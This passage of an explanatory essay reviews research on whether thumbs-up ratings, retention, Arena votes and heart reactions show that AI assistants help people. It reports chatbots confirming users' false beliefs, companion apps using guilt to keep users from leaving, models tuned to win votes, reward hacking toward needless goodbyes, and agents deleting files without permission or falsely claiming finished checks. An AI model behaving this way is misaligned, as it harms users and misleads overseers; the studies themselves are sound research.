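| What the classifier found | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, of any of the three kinds | Above average |
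| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had adopted a value judgement that was not their own | Well below average |
| The user had acted against their own values or judgement | Well below average |

The second row is the most troubling. In one group of about fifty such cases, people had come to believe, for instance, that intelligence agencies were watching them or that someone was secretly in love with them. Some lost money, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most kept these beliefs, and people in this position tended to rate their conversations positively.

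People in the last row had often sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They knew something had gone wrong, so they had a reason to press thumbs-down. But someone who sincerely holds a false belief thinks it's true, and may be grateful to whoever confirmed it.

A rating can therefore reflect a harm only if the user notices it before rating. Some harms appear only later. For example, someone may approve a draft message and learn the next day that the recipient has blocked them. Asking users again some weeks later would reveal some of these regrets, but not false beliefs that users still hold.

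Some of the contrast between the rows comes from the definitions. The classifier counted a distorted value judgement or action as actualised only if the user had expressed regret or something close to it, and people who have just said they regret following Claude's advice are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. It required no regret for false beliefs, and the evidence it accepted included remarks such as "thanks for opening my eyes", which come from satisfied people. So the ratings don't show that users mind bad actions more than false beliefs. People who acted against their values without saying so are missing from the last row, and they may have given high ratings too. The row on value judgements probably also rests on few cases, since Sharma and colleagues found no actualised ones among the 1.5 million conversations from December.

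This problem doesn't undermine the narrower conclusion that people can be badly misled and still rate the conversation highly. A developer that saw only the ratings would have counted those conversations as successes.

### Other reasons for the high ratings

The first row of the table, on potential alone, covers far more conversations but is harder to interpret because most of them are probably moderate cases. In the December sample, moderate potential for action distortion was about fifty times as common as severe potential, so the row is weak evidence of how people rate the worst conversations.

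Part of the difference may come from when people gave their ratings. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.6 per cent in November 2025. Disempowerment potential also became more common, particularly after May 2025, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, but their thumbs-up rate was compared with the average for the whole period. The highest-rated months averaged 83.7 per cent, so timing alone could account for up to about four points of any difference.

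Subject matter is a less likely explanation. Users give a thumbs-down to code that doesn't work, which could make personal conversations look good by comparison, but Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject they checked.

The ratings are also a rough measure, because users probably choose to rate conversations that were unusually good or bad. The analysis applies each rating to the whole conversation, though a user may have liked one part and ignored the part that the classifier flagged.

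The classifier also makes mistakes. In a test of 350 judgements on 50 conversations, it matched a human's grade exactly 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. Even one-level errors matter, because they can move a conversation from mild to moderate, and the comparison of ratings depends on that boundary.

The biggest unknown is how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. The experiments on personal conflicts tested this for flattery, and people preferred the flattering version. No similar comparison exists for the scripts and decisions that make up much of the potential for action distortion.

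Sharma and colleagues also tried a measure closer to an adoption metric. They checked whether each subject's share of rated conversations was higher in months when more of its conversations had disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence that users want disempowering answers, because any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will correlate, even if neither affects the other. The researchers also note that if disempowering answers put people off in every subject, but least in mental health, mental health would still gain a larger share of the remaining conversations.

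### What a preference model selects

High ratings for harmful conversations do more damage if a developer trains on them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model of the kind developers use to score answers during training. Its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, not simply to predict thumbs-up ratings. The test had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user's message that invited a disempowering answer, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision.
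2. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew such answers from a model with instructions to validate users and tell them what to do.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, wrote 32 answers to each of the 360, and Opus 4.5 judged which of them supported disempowerment.
4. The preference model chose its favourite from a random set of N answers, with N rising to 32.

This procedure is called best-of-N sampling. A larger N gives the preference model more answers to choose from, so its scoring has more influence on the result. Suppose that half of all answers to a prompt are disempowering. A preference model whose scores don't depend on whether an answer is disempowering will choose a disempowering one half the time, whatever N is. With five answers, a model that always scores disempowering answers lower will choose one only when all five are disempowering, which happens about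 3 per cent of the time, while a model that always scores them higher will choose one about 97 per cent of the time.

The real preference model behaved much like the indifferent one, in that choosing from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering ones. This is a better result than the thumbs ratings might have suggested, and it suggests that a developer can use human preferences without strongly rewarding disempowering answers. But the preference model also gave little protection against them, although its makers had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers. The test can't rule out a larger effect in practice, because the prompts were artificial and picking the best of 32 answers usually optimises for the score much less strongly than training a model on it does.

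The grading was also noisy. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, and sometimes did so on answers with identical advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant could learn to add such phrases without giving users any more control.

One of the paper's examples shows how debatable the judgements can be. A user who had not eaten by the afternoon and had a report due at five o'clock asked the AI to "just decide for me". One answer told them to stop and eat, rest for ten minutes, then work for 45. The other also recommended eating first, but said that the user knew their own situation better and asked what sounded more doable. The grader classed only the first answer as disempowering. The preference model scored the first answer 0.84 and the second −0.14. If the scores follow the standard formula, people would choose the first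 answer about 73 per cent of the time.

Many people would agree with the preference model's choice here. The user had asked not to have to decide, and there is no sign that eating lunch conflicted with their values. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", which by their own definition is not a harm in itself. But they also describe people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and who wanted instructions before almost everything they did. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether it came from one of these people or from someone having a bad afternoon. Telling the two apart would require following the same person across many conversations, and the study examined each conversation on its own.

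## Companion chatbots, attachment and well-being

Unlike a thumbs-up, which records one moment in a conversation, retention and time spent cover weeks or months. That is long enough for people to get bored or notice that a product isn't helping them, so these measures might seem more reliable. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, are a hard test of that idea. Most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so their developers profit when users stay longer, whether or not the extra time benefits them.

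### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two normally go together, but a person can have one without the other. In severe cases, such as gambling addiction, people pursue something that harms them. More often, they spend time on something that benefits them little instead of sleeping, exercising or seeing friends. A rating after a conversation mostly reflects liking and retention mostly reflects wanting, but neither measures whether the person is better off.

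Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether wanting and liking diverge when people talk to a friendly AI. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, using a steering vector, which is a pattern of numbers that makes the model warmer when added to its internal activity and colder when subtracted. The warm, "relationship-seeking" versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user. The cold, "relationship-avoiding" versions were formal and impersonal.

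In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the version, the topic (personal and emotional matters or British politics) and whether the model remembered earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

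| Rating from 0 to 100 | Average lead of warm versions over cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | No significant difference | Little change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points | Fell with all versions, faster with warm ones |
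| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | Asked only before and after |

The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank because people tired of them and slowly came to enjoy the cold ones more. A company that compared the two after one conversation would have seen a lead nearly three times as large as the one after twenty. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overstate how much people will later approve of warm behaviour.

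The evidence on wanting is less direct. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and it is normal to feel sad when something pleasant ends. Users who lost GPT-4o also grieved, and some of them had good reasons to value it. But participants felt less understood as the novelty wore off, whereas people usually feel better understood as a friendship deepens.

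The researchers compared each person's trends in wanting and liking, and found that 23 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less. Individual trends are noisy, so some people would fit this pattern by chance, and the difference between the randomised conditions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

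Using a warm version for a month had no discernible effect on mental or social health. The trial measured these with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection. The estimated difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10, so a large average benefit or harm is very unlikely. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but this effect also faded over the month. Those who discussed their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

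These comparisons are between kinds of chatbot, so they can't show whether either kind was better than no chatbot. Still, the warm versions led to more engagement, attachment and intention to seek AI companionship, with no measurable benefit to people's health. Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, not far above the level Kirk and colleagues estimated for a typical model released in 2025.

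### Replies to people who say goodbye

People can also want something for only a minute or two, as when they stay in a conversation they had meant to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, ran 200 short conversations on each of six companion apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side, and ended each one with a farewell. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of replies to the farewell used a tactic the researchers classed as emotionally manipulative, such as guilt or a hint at something the user would miss. Rates ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and operates as a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics.

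The audit doesn't show that any company planned these replies, since a chatbot playing a clingy character could produce them unprompted. To measure their effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read a similar exchange, imagined using the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

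| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

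The hint kept people about six times as long as a plain goodbye. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages people sent. Enjoyment did not explain the effect, because when De Freitas and colleagues tested the hint again with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left enjoyment unchanged. Some of the extra messages came from angry people telling the chatbot off. In 250 conversations where people had replied to a manipulative message, about three quarters of the people said again that they were leaving.

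If such tactics drove users away, measuring retention would reveal a problem that session length doesn't. The last column partly supports this, because pleading and pretended force made people much more inclined to quit, but the hint, which held people longest, did not. These answers came from people who had only read an exchange, so they don't show whether users who stayed to hear the "one more thing" later came back or deleted the app.

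A minute and a half is little time for one person to lose, and many people would answer a friend who said the same thing. The tactic matters more if a developer chooses between versions of a companion by time spent, because the developer would then favor the tactic even if it pleased nobody. Legal disputes involving Character.ai and Chai already include arguments about addictive design. A company could not answer those arguments just by showing how long its users stay, since manipulation can also make them stay longer.

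### Following a chatbot's advice

Acting on a chatbot's advice is a stronger form of acceptance than talking to it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a study of 2,302 British adults, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of the first group said they had followed its advice, while 60 per cent of the control group said they had followed its tips about their hobbies. More than 60 per cent reported following the advice even when the stakes were high.

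Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt worse than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared, and well-being in both groups was roughly back to where it started. People who had followed the advice rated it about a point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better than people who hadn't followed it. But this was also true of advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated in general, and some may have told the researchers what they thought they wanted to hear.

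The null result does not rule out that the advice was useful. Thinking about a problem can be unpleasant but worthwhile, and the benefits of a better career decision may take years to appear. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues also lacked a group that had no conversation at all, and a filter removed the few harmful suggestions before participants saw them. People also don't accept all the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. Luettgau and colleagues' trial does show that three quarters of people can report acting on a chatbot's advice without any detectable gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

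### Heavy use and loneliness

The most cited trial on time spent with chatbots, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28.

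People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study and socialised less. They also showed more emotional dependence, such as distress at being separated from the chatbot, and more compulsive use. These relationships held after the researchers adjusted for people's initial scores.

The trial randomised how people used ChatGPT but not how much. Suppose someone's relationship ends in the second week. They will probably be lonelier by the fourth week and may also talk to ChatGPT more, so heavier use would be associated with more loneliness even if the chatbot has no effect or helps a little. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day can't correct for a breakup that happened later.

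On average, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues don't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because their study had no group without a chatbot and the season could have caused both.

Longer use was not always associated with worse outcomes. People spent the most time with the engaging voice chatbot, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, yet voice users were less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time. That advantage disappeared among heavy users. Adjusting for time spent also weakens the comparison, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it.

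Longer studies have found similar correlations. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.ai, and 439 of them again about a year later. The most intensive users at the start were more likely to still be using it, so they would count as successes in a retention figure. But people with heavier use at the second survey reported lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person accounted for most of this difference. Because the second survey measured all three at once, Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether using the chatbot reduced people's time with friends or people used it more because they already saw friends less.

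The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. Loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other. Folk told 404 Media that this suggested a feedback loop, but cautioned against calling it a spiral because other changes in people's lives could cause both.

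### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether AI use causes loneliness by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Of the participants, 84 per cent used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than for company.

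Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group, a small effect equal to about a tenth of the typical spread between people. The effect had not faded two weeks after the ban ended, when the difference was 0.16. People without AI also met more people in person and felt better supported, and they didn't spend significantly more or less time working. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. Their general mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

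The trial has several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in, and may have made an effort to see friends because the study was about giving up AI. In the one-day group, 26 per cent dropped out, compared with 14 per cent in the two-week group, though an analysis that corrected for this gave similar results. Participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial missed people who valued it more, much as METR's second experiment missed the programmers keenest on AI.

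The effect was no larger for people who used AI more each day, which does not fit well with the idea that time spent using AI causes loneliness. It was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people gradually make AI part of their routines and use it for small tasks that used to involve someone else.

If they are right, someone rating a good recipe from an assistant would hardly notice that it had replaced a phone call to their mother. But the trial doesn't show that people were better off overall without AI, because it measured hours worked and not how much they got done. Zhao and colleagues would rather see assistants that help people work and talk with one another, and don't recommend giving up AI.

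### Trials in which companions helped

De Freitas, who led the study of farewells, also worked on the best-known evidence in companions' favour. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people rated their loneliness before and after 15 minutes of one activity. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 34 to 27 among those who talked to an AI companion and from 38 to 31 among those who talked to a human stranger. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the AI, and the researchers had excluded about half of the original sample, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question. The results held when they included those people.

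In a larger experiment, people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell after every day's session, by about six points on average, so short-term relief is well supported. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week among people who only filled in the daily questionnaire. The researchers therefore attribute the longer decline to taking part in a study, and a lasting effect from the chatbot is not well supported.

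The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer trial at the university, in which 296 first-term students spent two weeks texting another new student, talking to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary. But by the end, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, even though Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' did.

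The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations, both of which could have favoured the human. It also cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness companion had better well-being than those without one. Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, finds stronger evidence for chatbots that deliver structured therapy than for general companions. It regards harms such as dependency as documented in some groups but not yet measured across the population.

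| Study | Compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | The same people before the chat | 15 minutes | Less lonely straight afterwards |
| UBC | A diary, or texting a student | Two weeks | No better than a diary; only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | A colder chatbot | Four weeks | No significant difference in social health |
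| Zhao and colleagues | A one-day break from AI | Two weeks | Less lonely without AI |

These results are compatible. Someone can feel less alone for an hour after a chat and still be as lonely a month later, because the chat has not given them anyone to spend time with. The results also depend on what the companion is compared with. It easily beats sitting in silence, but it may do worse than a conversation the person would otherwise have had. Dunn, the senior author of the UBC trial, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that a companion might be worth more to an isolated elderly person.

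The same trial offers some support for retention as a measure. When it ended, the students who had been texting each other were the most likely to continue, so the activity that students were most likely to keep up was also the one that had helped most. But students were also more likely to keep talking to Sam than to keep up the diary, although Sam had not reduced their loneliness any more than the diary had. A company that offered only the chatbot and the diary would have taken this as evidence that its chatbot was working.

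## Choosing and training models by public votes and user reactions

In April 2023 researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a website called Chatbot Arena to find out which of two rival models the public would prefer. A company's retention figures can't show this because they cover only people who use its own product. Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026). Developers quote their Arena scores when they launch models.

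### From votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both. The site names the models only after the vote. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, this stops people from judging a model by its reputation. That is an advantage, since in the placebo experiments a description alone raised people's opinion of an imaginary AI assistant. But the site also doesn't tell voters which answer is correct.

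Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site uses the Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives every AI model a score and finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. The formula is the one preference models use, except that a score here belongs to a whole AI model and not to a single answer. Arena converts the scores to the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings. If A leads B by d points, then

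probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If A leads by 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win 1 ÷ 1.56, or about 64 of every 100 votes, leaving ties aside. With a lead of 10 points, A should win only about 51, so a model can rank several places above another even though voters hardly distinguish them.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 50 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged. If every developer made its models more flattering by the same amount, the leaderboard might not change.

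Chiang and colleagues found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is a good reason to take the votes seriously. However, *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges more reliable, but it did not significantly improve the ratings of crowd workers, perhaps because asking people about accuracy doesn't give them the knowledge to judge it.

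### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The announcement advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, which ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score belonged to a different version of the model, which the announcement called "an experimental chat version" in a phrase that was easy to overlook. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first attributed the rank to the released model and then added a correction.

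Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests and adding the released version to the site. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By April 12 the released version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025). Users had already noticed that it lacked the experimental model's expressive, emoji-filled answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

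The gaps between neighbouring models were often tiny, so a fall of thirty places was less severe than it sounds. The Decoder also noted that old Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was much more widely used. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the released version 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time, on an index that combines many capability tests. The two lists cover different models, so 15th and 32nd aren't directly comparable, but Maverick seems to have been a respectable model that was nowhere near second best.

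People really did prefer the experimental version's answers, but their votes weren't evidence about the model Meta released. Because Meta had tuned the experimental version to win votes, the votes were also weaker evidence of general ability than they would have been for a model without that tuning, as Goodhart's law would predict.

### Testing many versions in private

Meta could also choose which version to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), an analysis of two million Arena contests, found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed versions before the Llama 4 release, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. A developer could see each version's score privately and publish only the best. The paper discloses that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on Arena.

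Choosing the highest of several scores favours scores that are high by luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 11 points. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high, enough for roughly three extra votes in every 100.

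Selection can raise a score more when the versions differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better than the other on some tests, and they scored 1059 and 1097. Their simulation suggests still larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about the size, giving about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

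Arena disputed much of this. It pointed out that the simulation's result depends on how much the versions vary, an amount the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. The identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025. Singh and colleagues had seen no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could test privately.

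Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove the effect of choosing the most appealing version. If one of 27 versions wins because it is more cheerful, later voters will probably like that too, and its lead will last. Arena regards a lasting lead as a real improvement and thinks helping developers find their best model is part of its job. This view is reasonable if voters' preferences mostly follow quality, but choosing models this way makes any weakness in voters' judgement matter more.

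Developers can also train on data from Arena, which shares conversations with companies that test models there. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from Arena, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The added data had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted. Other researchers have found that training on evaluators' approval can raise approval without making answers more correct.

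### Adjusting votes for style

Since August 2024 Arena has offered a second ranking that tries to separate what a model says from how it presents it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Each β is a model's strength after the adjustment, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly voters respond to that difference. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. If A's answer is three times as long as B's, z is 0.5. If γ is also 1 and the models are equally strong, A wins 62 per cent of the votes, and the formula attributes the 12 points above 50 to length instead of to A's strength.

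Li and colleagues adjusted for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjustment can also lower a model's score unfairly. An answer to a mathematics question that sets out each step is longer and often better, and the formula can't separate the appeal of the steps from the appeal of the length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and would like to run randomised trials.

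The adjustment also misses any style feature that it doesn't include. The experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder, probably because its emojis and enthusiasm weren't among the four features. In a follow-up, Arena added the number of emojis and a five-step scale of tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. When Arena also adjusted for these features, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

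Tone is sometimes part of what the user asked for, though. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time. Arena attributes this to people who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are disappointed when it won't. Adjusting for tone treats these requested insults the same way as unwanted praise. Even a perfect adjustment for style would not show whether an answer was true.

### How Arena works now

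Developers may still test several unreleased versions anonymously and see the results in private. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the other rules. Only models that the public can use appear on the leaderboard, and if scoring began before release, the score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. To have a score published for a model available early on Arena, a developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the model if the two differ. These rules address the mismatch in the Maverick case, but a developer can still release whichever of its versions voters like most.

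Votes now come from ordinary use as well. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Arena has turned a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons between two models since March 2026, and has counted the resulting votes since May. These voters tended to favour the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, even though the two models being compared were chosen at random. Arena now corrects for both biases. It could detect them because it knew where each answer appeared and which company made each model, but it had no similar record of which answers were true.

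In July 2026 Arena began to measure the factual accuracy of answers. It split answers from about 170,000 contests into more than two million checkable claims and had AI agents search the web to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. Text answers averaged five claims, of which 87 per cent were true. Across models, factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the public's votes, and Arena called the two "largely orthogonal", meaning that neither is a good predictor of the other.

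Arena also reports that most of the models voters liked best lost points as accuracy counted for more. When two measures are only weakly related, the leaders on one will usually do less well on any combination of the two, just as the tallest students in a class would usually drop down a ranking that also counted their marks. The finding therefore shows that votes contain little information about which models get facts right, not that voters prefer false claims. The checkers also make mistakes, and a model can look accurate by making few claims, since Arena doesn't penalise models for saying little.

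Visitors to Arena can choose a leaderboard that gives accuracy a 25 per cent weight, but the default ranking still leaves accuracy out. Arena has moved further from votes for AI agents. In October it introduced an Alignment Index, based on 90,000 real sessions, that covers unauthorised actions and false reports of finished work. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made (Arena, 2026). A user who believed such a claim would have no reason to vote against the model.

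Arena has found new uses for its votes. Since July 30, it has used AI models trained on earlier votes to rate new models immediately, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). It has also trained image generators on five million votes and a list of explicit criteria, and one of these generators rose to second place on Arena's own leaderboard. This training may be just what users need for pictures they mainly want to look at. But the rank is not an independent check on the training, because it also depends on users' votes. OpenAI's A/B test of its April update was not an independent check either.

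### Training on heart reactions

Arena asks its visitors to choose, whereas users of Meta's chatbot sometimes react without being asked, by holding a finger on a reply and adding a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of training a chatbot to earn more hearts.

Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts better predicted retention. When the share of hearts among a user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. For thumbs-up ratings, the odds were 5 per cent higher. Meta thus chose one measure of user acceptance partly because it predicted another, and did not check either against what the chatbot had done for people.

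The researchers then trained a model on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave in live tests. Han and colleagues used these predictions as a reward signal, much as OpenAI had used thumbs ratings, alongside existing scores for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

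| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight (0.1) | High weight (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Under the new training, the number of messages that received a heart rose by 28 per cent, from 100 to 128 in every 100,000. The reactions of a very small minority therefore shaped the chatbot that everyone in that group used. The gain from the moderate weight is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 19 per cent.

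Most of the change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company, where people already gave most of them.

The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The prediction model learned this association, and the chatbot then learned to say goodbye. The version with the high weight on hearts repeatedly wished people a fantastic day when they had typed gibberish or just "ok". One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

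Meta's model, trained to earn heart reactions, said goodbye too early, which is nearly the opposite of the companion apps that pleaded with people not to leave. A company that rewarded long sessions would probably get the pleading. Neither behaviour has much to do with whether the user had finished. The early farewells may even have reduced retention, which was what had made hearts attractive as a reward. Han and colleagues suspected that such tricks could raise short-term approval but reduce longer-term engagement.

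Han and colleagues found that hearts mostly agreed with helpfulness but conflicted with safety, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal even when refusing is right. They tried filtering out such cases, which helped only slightly, and relied on the separate safety score to compensate. That score still fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. They considered the moderate weight a healthy balance and thought some trade-off unavoidable. They are more optimistic in their introduction, where they credit the training with up to 28 per cent more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", although the version with that gain had lost 16 per cent of its helpfulness score.

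It is unclear what that loss meant for users. The helpfulness score came from another model, which Meta had trained on expert annotators' choices between answers. A lower score therefore means that the chatbot had moved away from what annotators approved of and towards what users rewarded with hearts, but it does not measure how many more of its answers were wrong.

In Han and colleagues' experiment, a large gain in hearts could make up for a less helpful answer. To stop the needless goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score. This should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

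## A sepsis predictor adopted by hundreds of US hospitals

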